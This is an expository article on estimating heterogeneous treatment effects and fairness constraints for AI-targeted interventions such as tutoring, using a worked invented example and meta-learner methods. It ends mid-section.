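# Fairness Terms and Group Differences in Treatment Effects for AI-Driven Interventions

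## How one intervention can help some groups more than others

A treatment effect is the difference between a person's outcome with an intervention and the outcome the same person would have had without it. An intervention, or treatment, can be anything that someone does to a person or offers them, such as a drug, a training place or a tutor. Effects usually vary from person to person, and when they vary systematically, say between men and women, statisticians call them heterogeneous treatment effects. An average effect can hide these differences. For example, Moving to Opportunity, an American programme, gave housing vouchers to residents of public housing. The vouchers benefited girls and harmed boys, at least on some outcomes, according to Evidence for Action's *Do social interventions have different health effects for different people?* (2020).

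AI can be used in an intervention in two ways. One is to choose who receives it. English schools, for example, try to identify pupils who are likely to end up NEET (not in education, employment or training). Every local authority has access to a government tool that turns a young person's records into a risk score. The Department for Education's guidance on the tool, *Using a risk of NEET indicator (RONI) approach* (2026), advises schools to add their staff's own judgement and to focus support most on those at greatest risk. In *NEET Risk Index*, Addario, Wilson and colleagues (2026) built a more refined model for use earlier in a child's schooling, partly because the existing approach gives every risk factor the same weight. Whether the score comes from a short regression or a large language model, the intervention is the support that follows, such as mentoring, careers guidance or a ten-week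 taster course at a college.

In other cases, people receive the AI system itself. In April 2026 the British government invited companies to build AI tutors for pupils in Years 9 and 10 (roughly ages 13 to 15). According to the government's announcement, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, the tutors could reach 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year and would be available nationally from 2027. By late June the government had picked six companies, as Computer Weekly reported in *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026).

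A tutoring tool can help or harm students directly, but a model that selects who gets support affects people only through that support, so it can predict well and still help nobody. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) cites two American examples. At Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which flags school pupils at risk of dropping out, seems to have had little or no effect, though the evidence is observational.

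### Potential outcomes and their averages

The standard definition of an intervention's effect on a person is the difference between two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it. If a student would pass a course with a tutor and fail it without one, then $Y(1)=1$, $Y(0)=0$, and the tutor's effect on that student is $Y(1)-Y(0)=1$.

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without an intervention. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and illustrated it with a fourth-grader who takes either a new year-long arithmetic programme or the standard one. At the end of the year, the school has the child's test score from one programme and no score from the other to compare it with.

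Holland's way round the problem is to give up on the individual and ask about a population. The mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, so

$$\text{ATE} = E[Y(1)-Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)].$$

The two terms on the right can be estimated from different people, with one mean coming from tutored students and the other from untutored students. The difference between the means is the average treatment effect (ATE). If 70% of a year group would pass with tutors for all and 60% with tutors for none, the ATE of tutoring is 10 percentage points. This approach works only if the two sets of students are comparable. Random assignment ensures that they are, but in ordinary records they often aren't (the next section covers estimation).

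The group average treatment effect (GATE) is the mean effect within one named group, such as the effect of tutoring among girls. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the mean effect among people with the same recorded characteristics $X$, written $E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x]$. One example is the effect among 14-year-old girls who attended fewer than 85% of lessons. The literature uses these terms loosely. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a widely used guide for people who run field experiments, also uses CATE for a group's average effect. A CATE is still an average, so two girls with identical records may respond quite differently to the same tutor, and we can't tell from $X$ which of them gained, however much data we have.

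Group membership may be uncertain. *Estimating Group Average Treatment Effects in High-Risk Populations with Unobserved Target Membership* (2026) estimates the GATE among high-risk people when the data do not record who is at high risk. It weights each person by their probability of being at high risk.

Unlike these quantities, baseline risk is the predicted chance of a bad outcome without the intervention, so it depends only on $Y(0)$. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gives the example of a child-welfare hotline, where the baseline risk is the chance that someone refers the child again within six months if the hotline worker decides against an investigation. Past records can mislead because, where an investigation took place, it may have changed what happened next. The records for those cases don't show what would have happened without an investigation, which is the outcome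 the hotline needs to predict.

The people at highest risk are sometimes, but not always, the people an intervention would help most. Liu and colleagues discuss an American scheme that sent unemployed people to compulsory services and training based on how long a model expected them to stay on benefits. The expected duration was largely unrelated to how much the services helped them.

A treatment rule, or policy, is a function that maps a person's recorded characteristics to a treatment or to a probability of treatment. "Offer a tutor to every student whose predicted chance of failing exceeds 60%" is a treatment rule. An objective function is the quantity a designer wants the rule to maximize, such as the expected number of students who pass. The objective and the budget often determine the best rule. Suppose the objective is the expected number of passes and there are too few tutoring places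 for everyone. If a tutored student has a lower CATE than a student on the waiting list, swapping the two raises the expected number of passes. So the best rule ranks students by CATE and hands out places from the top until they run out, as Liu and colleagues also state in general form. The objective has no term for groups, so group membership affects who gets a place only when a group's members gain more or less from tutoring.

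### Treatment, effect and outcome

People who call an intervention "unequal" may mean that groups differ in how often they receive it, in how much it helps them, or in how they end up. The British tutoring announcement covers all three. The hope of reaching up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils concerns who receives the tool. The expectation that disadvantaged pupils will benefit the most is a claim about GATEs. The plan to halve the gap in results between poorer children and their peers concerns outcomes. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others, since a tutor that reaches every pupil but helps richer pupils slightly more would widen the gap.

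The same confusion can arise with harmful exposures. Evidence for Action gives the example of childhood asthma in the United States. Black children may breathe more of the pollutants that trigger asthma than white children do, and the same dose may also harm them more. Either difference would produce a gap in asthma rates, but each would need a different remedy.

For a time, Cook County, Illinois, used a chart that recommended supervised release, meaning release before trial under conditions such as electronic monitoring, for defendants above a certain risk score. Liu and colleagues estimated that supervision reduced missed court dates more, on average, for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants. Two people with the same score would therefore get the same recommendation and lose the same liberty, but one could expect to benefit less. Liu and colleagues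 caution that this gap may simply reflect other recorded characteristics that differ between the groups.

That caution applies widely. In Holland's framework, race and sex cannot be treatments, because a treatment must be something the same person could have received or gone without. A difference between two GATEs therefore only describes how the average effect differs between the groups. As EGAP notes, it should not be interpreted as the causal effect of belonging to one group instead of the other.

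### An invented population

Estimates in real cases are uncertain, so this example uses a hypothetical case where every number is known. A model must choose 2,000 of the 10,000 students in a course for tutoring, and the outcome is whether a student passes. Group A has 6,000 students, each with a 50% chance of passing without tutoring. Group B has 4,000 students, each with a 40% chance. In both groups, some students respond strongly to tutoring and others weakly, and the model can use the school's records to tell them apart. Tutoring one student does not affect any other student.

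| Students | Number | Chance of passing untreated | Effect of tutoring | Extra passes if all of them had a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong response | 2,000 | 50% | +0.30 | 600 |
| A, weak response | 4,000 | 50% | +0.10 | 400 |
| B, strong response | 500 | 40% | +0.25 | 125 |
| B, weak response | 3,500 | 40% | +0.05 | 175 |

The effects in the table are CATEs. Any single student either passes or fails, so an effect of 0.30 means that tutoring all 2,000 students in the first row would produce 600 more passes among them. The group averages follow by adding up and dividing:

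$$\text{GATE}_A = \frac{600+400}{6{,}000} = 16.7 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{GATE}_B = \frac{125+175}{4{,}000} = 7.5 \text{ points}.$$

For the whole population the ATE is $1{,}300/10{,}000$, or 13 points. That figure describes neither group well.

Tutoring is thus more than twice as effective in A as in B, for two reasons. Students of the same type gain 5 points less in B than in A. Strong responders also make up only one in eight of B's students, compared with one in three of A's. If B had A's mix of students, its GATE would be 11.7 points, so the difference in mix accounts for 4.2 points of the 9.2-point gap and the weaker response accounts for the other 5.

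If the model maximises total passes, it ranks everyone by CATE and gives all 2,000 places to the 2,000 strong responders in A, whose CATE is 0.30. The 500 strong responders in B get no places because their CATE is 0.05 lower, even though tutoring would help them far more than it would help most people in A.

The policy adds 600 passes, the most possible with 2,000 places. Group A goes from 3,000 passes to 3,600, a pass rate of 60%, while Group B stays at 1,600 passes, a rate of 40%. The gap between the groups' pass rates doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. Nobody in Group B is worse off, and the model produces this result without making errors or needing information about group membership. The result is acceptable under some fairness criteria but not others.

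How much of the 20-point gap comes from who got tutoring, and how much from what tutoring did? Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, provide a formula that separates them. Let $D$ be 1 for a tutored student and 0 otherwise, and let $\tau$ be the student's treatment effect. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_A(Y)-E_B(Y) ={}& [E_A(Y(0))-E_B(Y(0))] \\
&+ E_B(\tau)\,[E_A(D)-E_B(D)] \\
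&+ E_A(D)\,[E_A(\tau)-E_B(\tau)] \\
&+ [\mathrm{Cov}_A(D,\tau)-\mathrm{Cov}_B(D,\tau)].
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the policy above, a third of A has a tutor and none of B does, which gives these values:

| Component | Source of the gap | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A would do better with no tutoring at all | 10.0 |
| Prevalence | A gets more of the tutoring: 7.5 × 1/3 | 2.5 |
| Effect | Tutoring helps A more on average: 1/3 × (16.7 − 7.5) | 3.1 |
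| Selection | A's places go to the students who gain most: 10.0 − 1/3 × 16.7 | 4.4 |

Selection, the component that Yu and Elwert added to earlier methods, accounts for the largest part of the widening here. Tutoring in A goes to students who benefit more from it, while B gets no tutoring. The school could remove this component by drawing lots for the 2,000 places within A. The gap would then shrink by 4.4 points, but only because A would lose about 267 of the 600 extra passes, and no student in B would gain.

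The split between prevalence and effect depends partly on convention. The formula is based on raising B's tutoring rate to A's. If the school instead cut A's rate to B's, which is zero, the whole 5.6 points would count as prevalence and none as effect. The selection component would stay the same.

A school that can license an AI tutor for every student does not have to ration places. If all 10,000 students get the tutor, with the same effects as before, 1,300 more of them pass. Both groups gain, and both receive the treatment at the same rate, but group A now passes at 66.7% and group B at 47.5%. This gap of 19.2 points is almost as wide as when group A got every place.

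## Estimating effects for groups and for individuals

In the invented course, every effect was known. A real school has only its records of who had a tutor, who passed and what teachers knew about each student beforehand. Whether an analyst can estimate an effect from those records depends mostly on how the tutored students got their tutors, so the analyst should find that out before choosing a statistical method.

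### When records can reveal an effect

Average effects are easiest to estimate when treatment is randomly assigned. If students get tutors by lottery, the difference in pass rates between tutored and untutored students is an unbiased estimate of the ATE, and the same comparison within group A or group B gives an unbiased estimate of that group's GATE.

Without a lottery, the analyst has to rely on assumptions. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) state the two usual ones in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*. No unmeasured confounding means that, among students with the same recorded characteristics, having a tutor is unrelated to how they would do with or without one. Overlap means that every kind of student had some chance of getting a tutor and some chance of going without, so the propensity score $e(x)=P(D=1\mid X=x)$, the probability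 of treatment given the recorded characteristics, must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the school runs a pilot and draws lots separately in each group, giving tutors to half of group A and a tenth of group B. On average, 64.4% of the 3,400 tutored students pass, compared with 44.5% of the other 6,600. That 19.9-point difference is far above the true ATE of 13 because most tutored students come from group A, whose members pass more often even without tutoring. Comparing tutored with untutored students within each group gives the correct effects, 16.7 points for group A and 7.5 for group B, and weighting these by group size gives 13. Group membership is a confounder, but the school can adjust for it because it recorded each student's group.

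The same thing happens in real data. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Nie and Wager, 2017) reuses data from an American experiment with almost 1.9 million people on paid phone calls urging people to vote. The experimenters gave some kinds of people a higher chance of a call than others. A simple comparison suggests that a call raised turnout by 4 percentage points. After adjustment for the varying chances, any effect is smaller than 1 point.

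Adjustment can account only for variables that were recorded. If motivated students sought out tutors and nobody recorded motivation, more data would only make a wrong estimate of tutoring's effect more precise, and nobody could detect the error from the records alone.

Overlap can hold for the whole school and still fail inside a group. If the pilot had given no tutors to the weak responders in B, the records would contain no evidence of what tutoring does for 3,500 of B's 4,000 students. A model trained on everybody would still produce an estimate for them, most likely the 10-point effect on weak responders in A, which is twice the true effect for those in B. So it is worth counting treated and untreated people within each group, at each level of the propensity score, before fitting a model.

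### The effect within a named group

With a randomised trial and a group chosen in advance, the GATE needs no machine learning. It is the difference in means among the group's members:

$$\widehat{\text{GATE}}_g = \bar{Y}_{g,\,\text{treated}} - \bar{Y}_{g,\,\text{untreated}}.$$

The characteristic that defines a group must predate the treatment. EGAP warns against splitting people by anything the treatment could have changed. For example, students who attended more than 85% of lessons during the tutoring term are not a suitable group, because some may have attended that often only because they had a tutor.

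A regression with an interaction term gives both GATEs and their difference at once. With $D$ marking tutored students as before, let $G$ be 1 for students in group B and fit

$$Y = \alpha + \beta D + \gamma G + \delta DG + \varepsilon.$$

In the invented course the coefficients have these values:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Pass rate of untutored students in A | 0.500 |
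| $\beta$ | Effect of tutoring in A | 0.167 |
| $\gamma$ | B's pass rate minus A's, without tutoring | −0.100 |
| $\delta$ | Effect in B minus effect in A | −0.092 |

The effect in B is $\beta+\delta$, or 7.5 points. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect in whichever group has $G=0$, though it is commonly misread as the average effect for everyone. With only these two yes-or-no variables, the regression reproduces the four group means exactly. But it also gives a standard error for $\delta$, the difference in effects between the groups, and lets the analyst add other pre-treatment characteristics to make the estimate more precise. The next section covers whether $\delta$ differs from zero by more than chance.

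### The S-, T- and X-learners

Comparing means stops working once the analyst wants a CATE based on dozens of characteristics, because few students share the same full record. Machine-learning models can predict from many characteristics, but they need training examples in which the value to be predicted is known, and nobody's record contains their own treatment effect. Künzel and colleagues use the term meta-learner for a method that estimates treatment effects without such examples by combining ordinary prediction models, or base learners. A base learner might be a regression, a neural network or a random forest (an average of many decision trees). Most of the methods below start from $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$, the expected outcomes with and without treatment for people with characteristics $x$. A hat, as in $\hat\mu_1$, marks an estimate.

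The S-learner ("S" for single) trains one model on everybody, with the treatment as just another input. It predicts each student's outcome with the treatment switched on and again with it switched off, and subtracts:

$$\hat\tau_S(x) = \hat\mu(x,1) - \hat\mu(x,0).$$

Because the model handles the treatment like any other input, it may use it little or not at all. That helps if the treatment really does nothing for most people. Otherwise it biases the estimates towards zero, as Künzel and colleagues saw in one of their field experiments. The model can also miss effects specific to small groups. To find that tutoring works differently in B, it has to keep a term that combines treatment with group, and most algorithms keep a term only if it improves prediction across the whole dataset. If B is small, dropping the term barely worsens prediction, and the model then applies the effect found in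 A to B's students.

The T-learner ("T" for two) trains one model on treated people and another on untreated people:

$$\hat\tau_T(x) = \hat\mu_1(x) - \hat\mu_0(x).$$

It does well when both sets are large and the two outcome functions have little in common. Its weakness is that it fits each model without reference to the other. Künzel and colleagues illustrate this with ten treated people, many untreated people and a constant treatment effect. Ten points support only a straight line, while the plentiful untreated data support a curve with jumps in it, so subtracting one from the other gives an estimated effect that also jumps. Nie and Wager make the same point about penalised regression, where shrinking each model's coefficients towards zero separately can push the difference between them away from zero.

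This failure is serious when comparing groups because it can produce a false disparity. If few of group B's students had tutors, the model of tutored students will be cruder for B than the model of untutored students, and the mismatch will look like an unusual response to tutoring.

The X-learner, which Künzel and colleagues introduced, repairs much of this in four steps:

1. Fit $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ as in the T-learner.
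2. Fill in each person's missing outcome with a prediction. A treated person's imputed effect is $Y-\hat\mu_0(X)$, and an untreated person's is $\hat\mu_1(X)-Y$.
3. Regress the imputed effects on the characteristics, separately for treated and untreated people, to get $\hat\tau_1(x)$ and $\hat\tau_0(x)$.
4. Average the two, usually with the propensity score as the weight: $\hat\tau_X(x) = \hat e(x)\,\hat\tau_0(x) + [1-\hat e(x)]\,\hat\tau_1(x)$.

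Suppose a student's predicted chance of passing is 60% with a tutor and 50% without. If she had a tutor and passed, her imputed effect is $1-0.5=0.5$. If she had no tutor and failed, it is $0.6-0=0.6$. In group B of the pilot, a tenth of students had tutors, so the formula puts 90% of the weight on $\hat\tau_1$. This estimate compares tutored students' real results with predictions from the better model, which was trained on the far more numerous untutored students.

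Künzel and colleagues tested this on a mailing that threatened to tell people's neighbours whether they had voted. The mailing went to 38,218 people, and another 191,243 were controls. In simulations that kept this imbalance, the X-learner had the smallest error in small samples and the T-learner had the largest. The X-learner helps less when a group is small in both arms, because then neither model is accurate. Errors in $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\mu_1$ also carry over into the imputed effects. The R-learner and the DR-learner are designed to prevent this.

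### The R-learner

Nie and Wager's R-learner begins by predicting two things from a student's characteristics: the outcome, $m(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$, ignoring whether the student had a tutor, and the chance of treatment, $e(x)$. A formula that the economist Peter Robinson used in 1988 connects the two prediction errors:

$$Y - m(X) = [D-e(X)]\,\tau(X) + \varepsilon.$$

In words, a student does better than expected to the extent that she got more treatment than expected, multiplied by her effect, plus noise. The R-learner looks for the effect function that makes this fit best:

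$$\hat\tau_R = \arg\min_\tau \; \frac1n\sum_i \Big\{[Y_i-\hat m^{(-i)}(X_i)] - [D_i-\hat e^{(-i)}(X_i)]\,\tau(X_i)\Big\}^2 + \Lambda(\tau).$$

The superscript $(-i)$ means that the prediction for student $i$ comes from a model fitted without that student's data. The last term, $\Lambda(\tau)$, penalises complicated effect functions. Because this penalty applies directly to the effect, it favours a simple one, whereas the T-learner penalises its two outcome models separately, which can produce a complicated effect.

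Minimizing the same loss is equivalent to running a weighted regression that predicts $(Y-\hat m)/(D-\hat e)$, with weight $(D-\hat e)^2$ for each person. That weight averages $e(1-e)$, which is largest when the probability of treatment, $e$, is one half and falls towards zero as $e$ approaches 0 or 1.

This matters for groups with unequal access. In the pilot, a student in A has an average weight of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and a student in B has $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. If the penalty is so strong that the R-learner settles on one effect for everybody, that effect will be

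$$\frac{6{,}000(0.25)(16.7)+4{,}000(0.09)(7.5)}{6{,}000(0.25)+4{,}000(0.09)} = 14.9 \text{ points}.$$

The true average is 13, and the true effect in B is half the estimate. In the simulations in *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026), R-learners often estimated the same effect for everybody when one arm was much bigger than the other, as did DR-learners that used elastic net, a penalised linear regression. Anyone who accepted that estimate would conclude that the groups respond alike.

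### The DR-learner and cross-fitting

The doubly robust (DR) learner gives every person a score, or pseudo-outcome, that equals their CATE on average. It starts from the T-learner's estimate and adds a correction based on how wrong the prediction was for the outcome that did occur. The version in Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, is

$$\hat\varphi = \hat\mu_1(X)-\hat\mu_0(X) + \frac{D-\hat e(X)}{\hat e(X)[1-\hat e(X)]}\,\big[Y-\hat\mu_D(X)\big],$$

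where $\hat\mu_D$ is the prediction for the treatment the person actually had.

The weak responders in group A make a convenient example. Their chance of passing is 0.6 with a tutor and 0.5 without, and suppose a coin toss decides who gets one. The fraction in the formula is then $0.5/0.25=2$ for a tutored student and $-2$ for an untutored one. Only four scores are possible:

| Student | Prediction error | Correction | Score |
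|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored, passes | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | +0.8 | **0.9** |
| Tutored, fails | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | −1.2 | **−1.1** |
| Untutored, passes | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −1.0 | **−0.9** |
| Untutored, fails | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | +1.0 | **1.1** |

None of these numbers is a sensible estimate of the effect on one student. An effect on passing can't exceed 1, and all four kinds of student have the same CATE of 0.10. The untutored student who failed scores 1.1 because she failed, and her score doesn't show that she would have passed with a tutor. A school that gave tutors to the students with the highest of these scores would pick untutored students who failed, followed by tutored students who passed.

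The scores are still correct on average. Among tutored students, 60% score 0.9 and 40% score −1.1, which averages 0.10. Among untutored students, half score −0.9 and half score 1.1, which also averages 0.10. The scores are therefore useful only after averaging or regression. Averaging them within group B estimates B's GATE, and regressing them on students' characteristics estimates CATEs. Averaging out the noise takes many students. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so the mean over 100 students has a standard error of about 0.1, which is as large as the effect itself.

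"Doubly robust" means that the scores average out correctly if either the propensity score or the outcome model is right. Suppose the outcome model is badly wrong and predicts 0.7 with a tutor and 0.3 without. The T-learner would give an effect of 0.40. The DR scores become 1.0 for tutored students who pass and −1.0 for those who fail, and −1.0 for untutored students who pass and 1.0 for those who fail. At the true pass rates, tutored students average 0.20 and untutored students 0, so the overall mean is still 0.10. In a randomised trial the school knows the propensity because it set it, so a poor outcome model makes the average less precise but does not bias it.

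In observational data both models will be somewhat wrong. Kennedy proves that the resulting extra error is at most proportional to the product of the two models' squared errors, which is very small when both errors are small. In one of his simulations the true effect was zero everywhere, but the outcome curve was jagged and the chance of treatment jumped from 10% to 90%. The T-learner's estimated effect was jagged too, while doubly robust estimates stayed close to zero and cut the squared bias by a factor of about 100.

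The scores need cross-fitting to work well. If a student's own result helped to train the outcome model, the model will have partly memorised it, so the prediction error will look too small and the correction will be too weak. Kennedy's procedure avoids this by splitting the data into three parts. The analyst trains the propensity model on one part and the outcome models on another, then computes and regresses the scores on the third. The analyst repeats this until each part has been used for every step, then averages the three results to get the final estimate. Nie and Wager's held-out predictions serve the same purpose in the R-learner.

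The DR-learner becomes unstable when propensities are close to 0 or 1. If only 5% of a group had tutors, the fraction in the formula is 20 for each tutored student. A tutored student with the predictions above who passes then scores $0.1+20\times0.4=8.1$, and a handful of such students can greatly change the estimate for a small group. Trimming or capping extreme propensities makes the estimate more stable, but it introduces some bias or leaves out the people whose treatment was unusual.

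### Causal forests

The causal forest builds effects directly into decision trees. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, draw many random subsamples of the data and grow a tree on each. A tree splits people by their characteristics, such as attendance above or below 85%, again and again until each final branch, or leaf, holds only a few similar people. The estimate for anyone who lands in a leaf $L$ is the difference in means inside it:

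$$\hat\tau(x) = \bar Y_{\text{treated in }L} - \bar Y_{\text{untreated in }L}.$$

The forest averages the estimates from all its trees. Later versions first subtract the expected outcome from the observed outcome and the expected treatment from the actual treatment, as in the R-learner.

If the same students were used both to choose the tree's splits and to compute the leaf means, the tree would tend to pick splits that look good by luck. Wager and Athey therefore require "honesty", for example by growing the tree on one subsample and computing the leaf means on another. They prove that, with honesty and overlap, the estimates are centred on the truth in large samples and have valid confidence intervals. This was an advance because most machine-learning methods of the time gave estimates with no margin of error.

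Small groups lack the large samples that causal forests rely on. Honesty reserves part of the data for choosing splits, which leaves less for estimating effects. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) omits it from its main simulations for this reason, citing earlier work in which forests without honesty did better in a trial-like setting. The causal forest's confidence intervals can also be too narrow. They covered the true effect less often than they should in the simulations in *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026), which imitate trials that randomise whole schools or clinics instead of individuals. And if the trees rarely split on group membership, a student in B shares her leaves mostly with students from A, so her estimate mostly reflects the effect on them.

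### Which learner to use

Recent comparisons of learners disagree partly because they measure different things. To measure a learner's accuracy, researchers need to know the true effects, so they simulate outcomes using real people's characteristics. With real outcomes, they can check accuracy only indirectly, such as by testing whether treated people did much better than untreated people among the 20% with the highest estimated effects.

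Panagopoulos (2026), in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, ran 19 methods on 112 partly simulated datasets and 5 real ones, though only S-, T- and X-learners on the largest dataset of each kind. Even within the simulated datasets, the method with the lowest error on simulated effects had an average rank of only 13 on the top-20% check. Rankings also did not carry over from simulated to real data. The X-learner and a neural network called DragonNet had the best average ranks on simulated data, while the DR-learner and R-learner had the best on real data. Simple methods with a strong base learner did well nearly everywhere. The top three overall were the T-, X- and S-learners built on XGBoost, a program for boosted decision trees, and the S-learner with XGBoost was the best single combination on real data.

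The newest competitors are pretrained models. TabPFN is a transformer (the kind of neural network behind large language models) that its developers trained on huge numbers of synthetic tables, so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. CausalPFN, Do-PFN and CausalFM apply the same idea to treatment effects directly. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation*, compared 17 methods of estimating CATEs on four partly simulated benchmarks:

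| Method | Average rank for CATE |
|---|---|
| MoE-Learner (Ma and Wolfinger's own) | 2.5 |
| CausalPFN | 3.5 |
| TabPFN | 4.0 |
| T-learner | 4.75 |
| X-learner | 8.25 |
| S-learner | 11.0 |
| Causal forest | 12.5 |
| Do-PFN | 13.0 |
| DR-learner with forests | 14.25 |
| CausalFM | 15.5 |

No method performed best on all four. Two of the pretrained models performed poorly despite doing well in their developers' own tests, which is a reason for caution about such tests. In *Do-PFN* (2025), the model significantly outperformed standard meta-learners across six case studies, and in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), CausalFM had the lowest error on most of ten synthetic datasets.

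The DR-learner ranks low in this table but high on Panagopoulos's real data, and the two results are hard to reconcile. The real-data result probably deserves more weight for someone deciding whom to treat, but Panagopoulos ran the DR-learner on only four real datasets and evaluated it with indirect checks instead of known effects. Both comparisons also score each method over a whole dataset, so a method could rank near the top and still be badly wrong about a small group.

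A reasonable default for a randomised trial is a DR-learner with the known treatment probabilities and a strong outcome model, such as XGBoost or TabPFN, alongside at least one other learner as a check. In *Personalizing Marketplace Policies with Competing Objectives and Constrained Experiments* (2026), a study of an online job marketplace, the X- and R-learners ranked people similarly on the main outcome (correlation 0.74), but the causal forest's ranking had a correlation of only about 0.35 with either. The study attributes this to good outcomes being too rare for the forest's small leaves. A small group can also have too few good outcomes, so it makes sense to compare learners within each group as well as overall.

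The data are often the bigger limit. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) applied DR scores to five real trials. The trials tested grants to very poor Indian families, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, the recorded characteristics were not enough to estimate individual differences in effect accurately. When this happens, an analyst can still report GATEs for a few groups named in advance.

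### Whether to include the protected attribute

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that a fairness rule or law uses to compare groups. An analyst may want to leave it out of the effect model so that people with otherwise identical records get identical estimates. Whether that is wise depends on which part of the model excludes it.

Leaving group membership out of the entire analysis can reintroduce confounding. In the pilot, group membership affected both the chance of getting a tutor and the chance of passing. An analyst who knew each student's response type but not their group would estimate the effect on weak responders at 13.9 points, when the true average effect for weak responders across both groups is 7.7 points.

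An analyst can use the attribute in training and leave it out of the final prediction. *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning* (Kim and Zubizarreta, 2023) presents a framework that allows this. With a DR-learner, the propensity and outcome models include the attribute, but the final regression of scores on characteristics does not. The estimates are then correct averages over both groups. In the invented course, they are 29.0 points for every strong responder and 7.7 for every weak one.

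However, those averages understate the difference between the groups. They imply a GATE of 14.8 in A and 10.3 in B, a gap of 4.4 points, while the true gap is 9.2. The 4.4 points come from the difference in mix, since A still has more strong responders. But a school that used the averages to choose students would lose few extra passes. If it drew lots among all 2,500 strong responders, B would get about 400 of the 2,000 places, and the school would gain 580 extra passes instead of 600.

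Leaving out the attribute also does not make treatment rates equal. Kim and Zubizarreta give an example in which the effect depends only on one variable other than the attribute, and that variable tends to be higher in one group. Treating everyone with a positive effect then means treating about 84% of one group and 16% of the other.

Including the attribute has limits too. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that a penalised model may still drop the group indicator. Training a separate model for each group prevents that, but each model then has less data, and overlap has to hold within every group. Sometimes the attribute is missing at training time, for legal or privacy reasons or because nobody asked about the group until later.

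A model used for an audit should include the group attribute, because the audit is meant to find out whether effects differ by group. It is less clear whether a model that will choose whom to treat should include it, and the answer depends on the law and the fairness criterion as much as on statistics.

### Putting a fairness constraint on the estimate

Instead of dropping the attribute, Kim and Zubizarreta use it to force the estimated effects to satisfy a fairness condition. They write the effect as a weighted sum of chosen features, $\beta^\top b(W)$, where $W$ includes the protected attribute, and solve

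$$\min_\beta\; E\big[\{Y(1)-Y(0)-\beta^\top b(W)\}^2\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|E[u_j\,\beta^\top b(W)]\big|\le\delta_j .$$

The objective on the left is to fit the true effects as closely as possible. Each constraint on the right limits one kind of disparity, determined by the function $u_j$, to a tolerance $\delta_j$. In the simplest case, the two groups' mean estimated effects may differ by at most $\delta$. Another version compares only people who match on some legitimate factor, and a third compares only people who benefit from the treatment.

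$Y(1)-Y(0)$ cannot be observed, so cross-fitted doubly robust scores replace it. The resulting estimates are also doubly robust, and standard optimisation software can solve the problem.

In the invented course, suppose the features are indicators for the four types of student and the tolerance is zero, so that both groups must have the same mean estimated effect. The best-fitting solution lowers every estimate in A by 3.7 points and raises every estimate in B by 5.5:

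| Students | True effect | Constrained estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A, strong response | 30.0 | 26.3 |
| A, weak response | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| B, strong response | 25.0 | 30.5 |
| B, weak response | 5.0 | 10.5 |

Both groups now average 13 points. B's strong responders come first and get 500 places, and strong responders in A get the other 1,500. The total gain falls from 600 extra passes to 575. Kim and Zubizarreta derive general bounds on this kind of loss.

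The constrained numbers are priority scores and no longer estimate the effect of tutoring. Tutoring raises the pass rate of B's strong responders by 25 points, but the constrained figure is 30.5. A school that reported the constrained figures to parents or auditors would mislead them, so anyone who uses these scores should keep the unconstrained estimates alongside.

Constraining the estimates also controls who gets treated only indirectly. With a tolerance above about 4.2 points, A's strong responders still rank first and the constraint changes nobody's treatment. Just below 4.2, all 500 places move to B at once. Even at zero tolerance, 25% of A and 12.5% of B get a tutor, because equal average estimates do not mean equal access.

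By contrast, if the version that matches people on a legitimate factor uses response type as that factor and sets the tolerance to zero, strong responders must have the same estimate in both groups, and so must weak responders. The best-fitting estimates are then 29.0 points for strong responders and 7.7 points for weak responders, the same as when the group was left out of the final regression.

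## Checking whether an estimated difference between groups is real

A tutoring trial would not produce estimates of exactly 16.7 points for group A and 7.5 for group B, because chance decides which students are assigned to each arm. Two groups with identical true effects will still show some gap in their estimates, and noise can easily hide a real gap. The reliability of an estimated gap depends mostly on how many people took part and how many comparisons the analyst tried before reporting it.

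### How many people a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a trial gives a statistically significant result when the true effect has a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. That requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate, because the significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors from zero and the true effect must be another 0.84 beyond it for 80% of trials to reach the threshold.

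Suppose a trial gives tutors to half of its $n$ students. A pass-or-fail outcome has a variance of about 0.25 when roughly half the students pass, so

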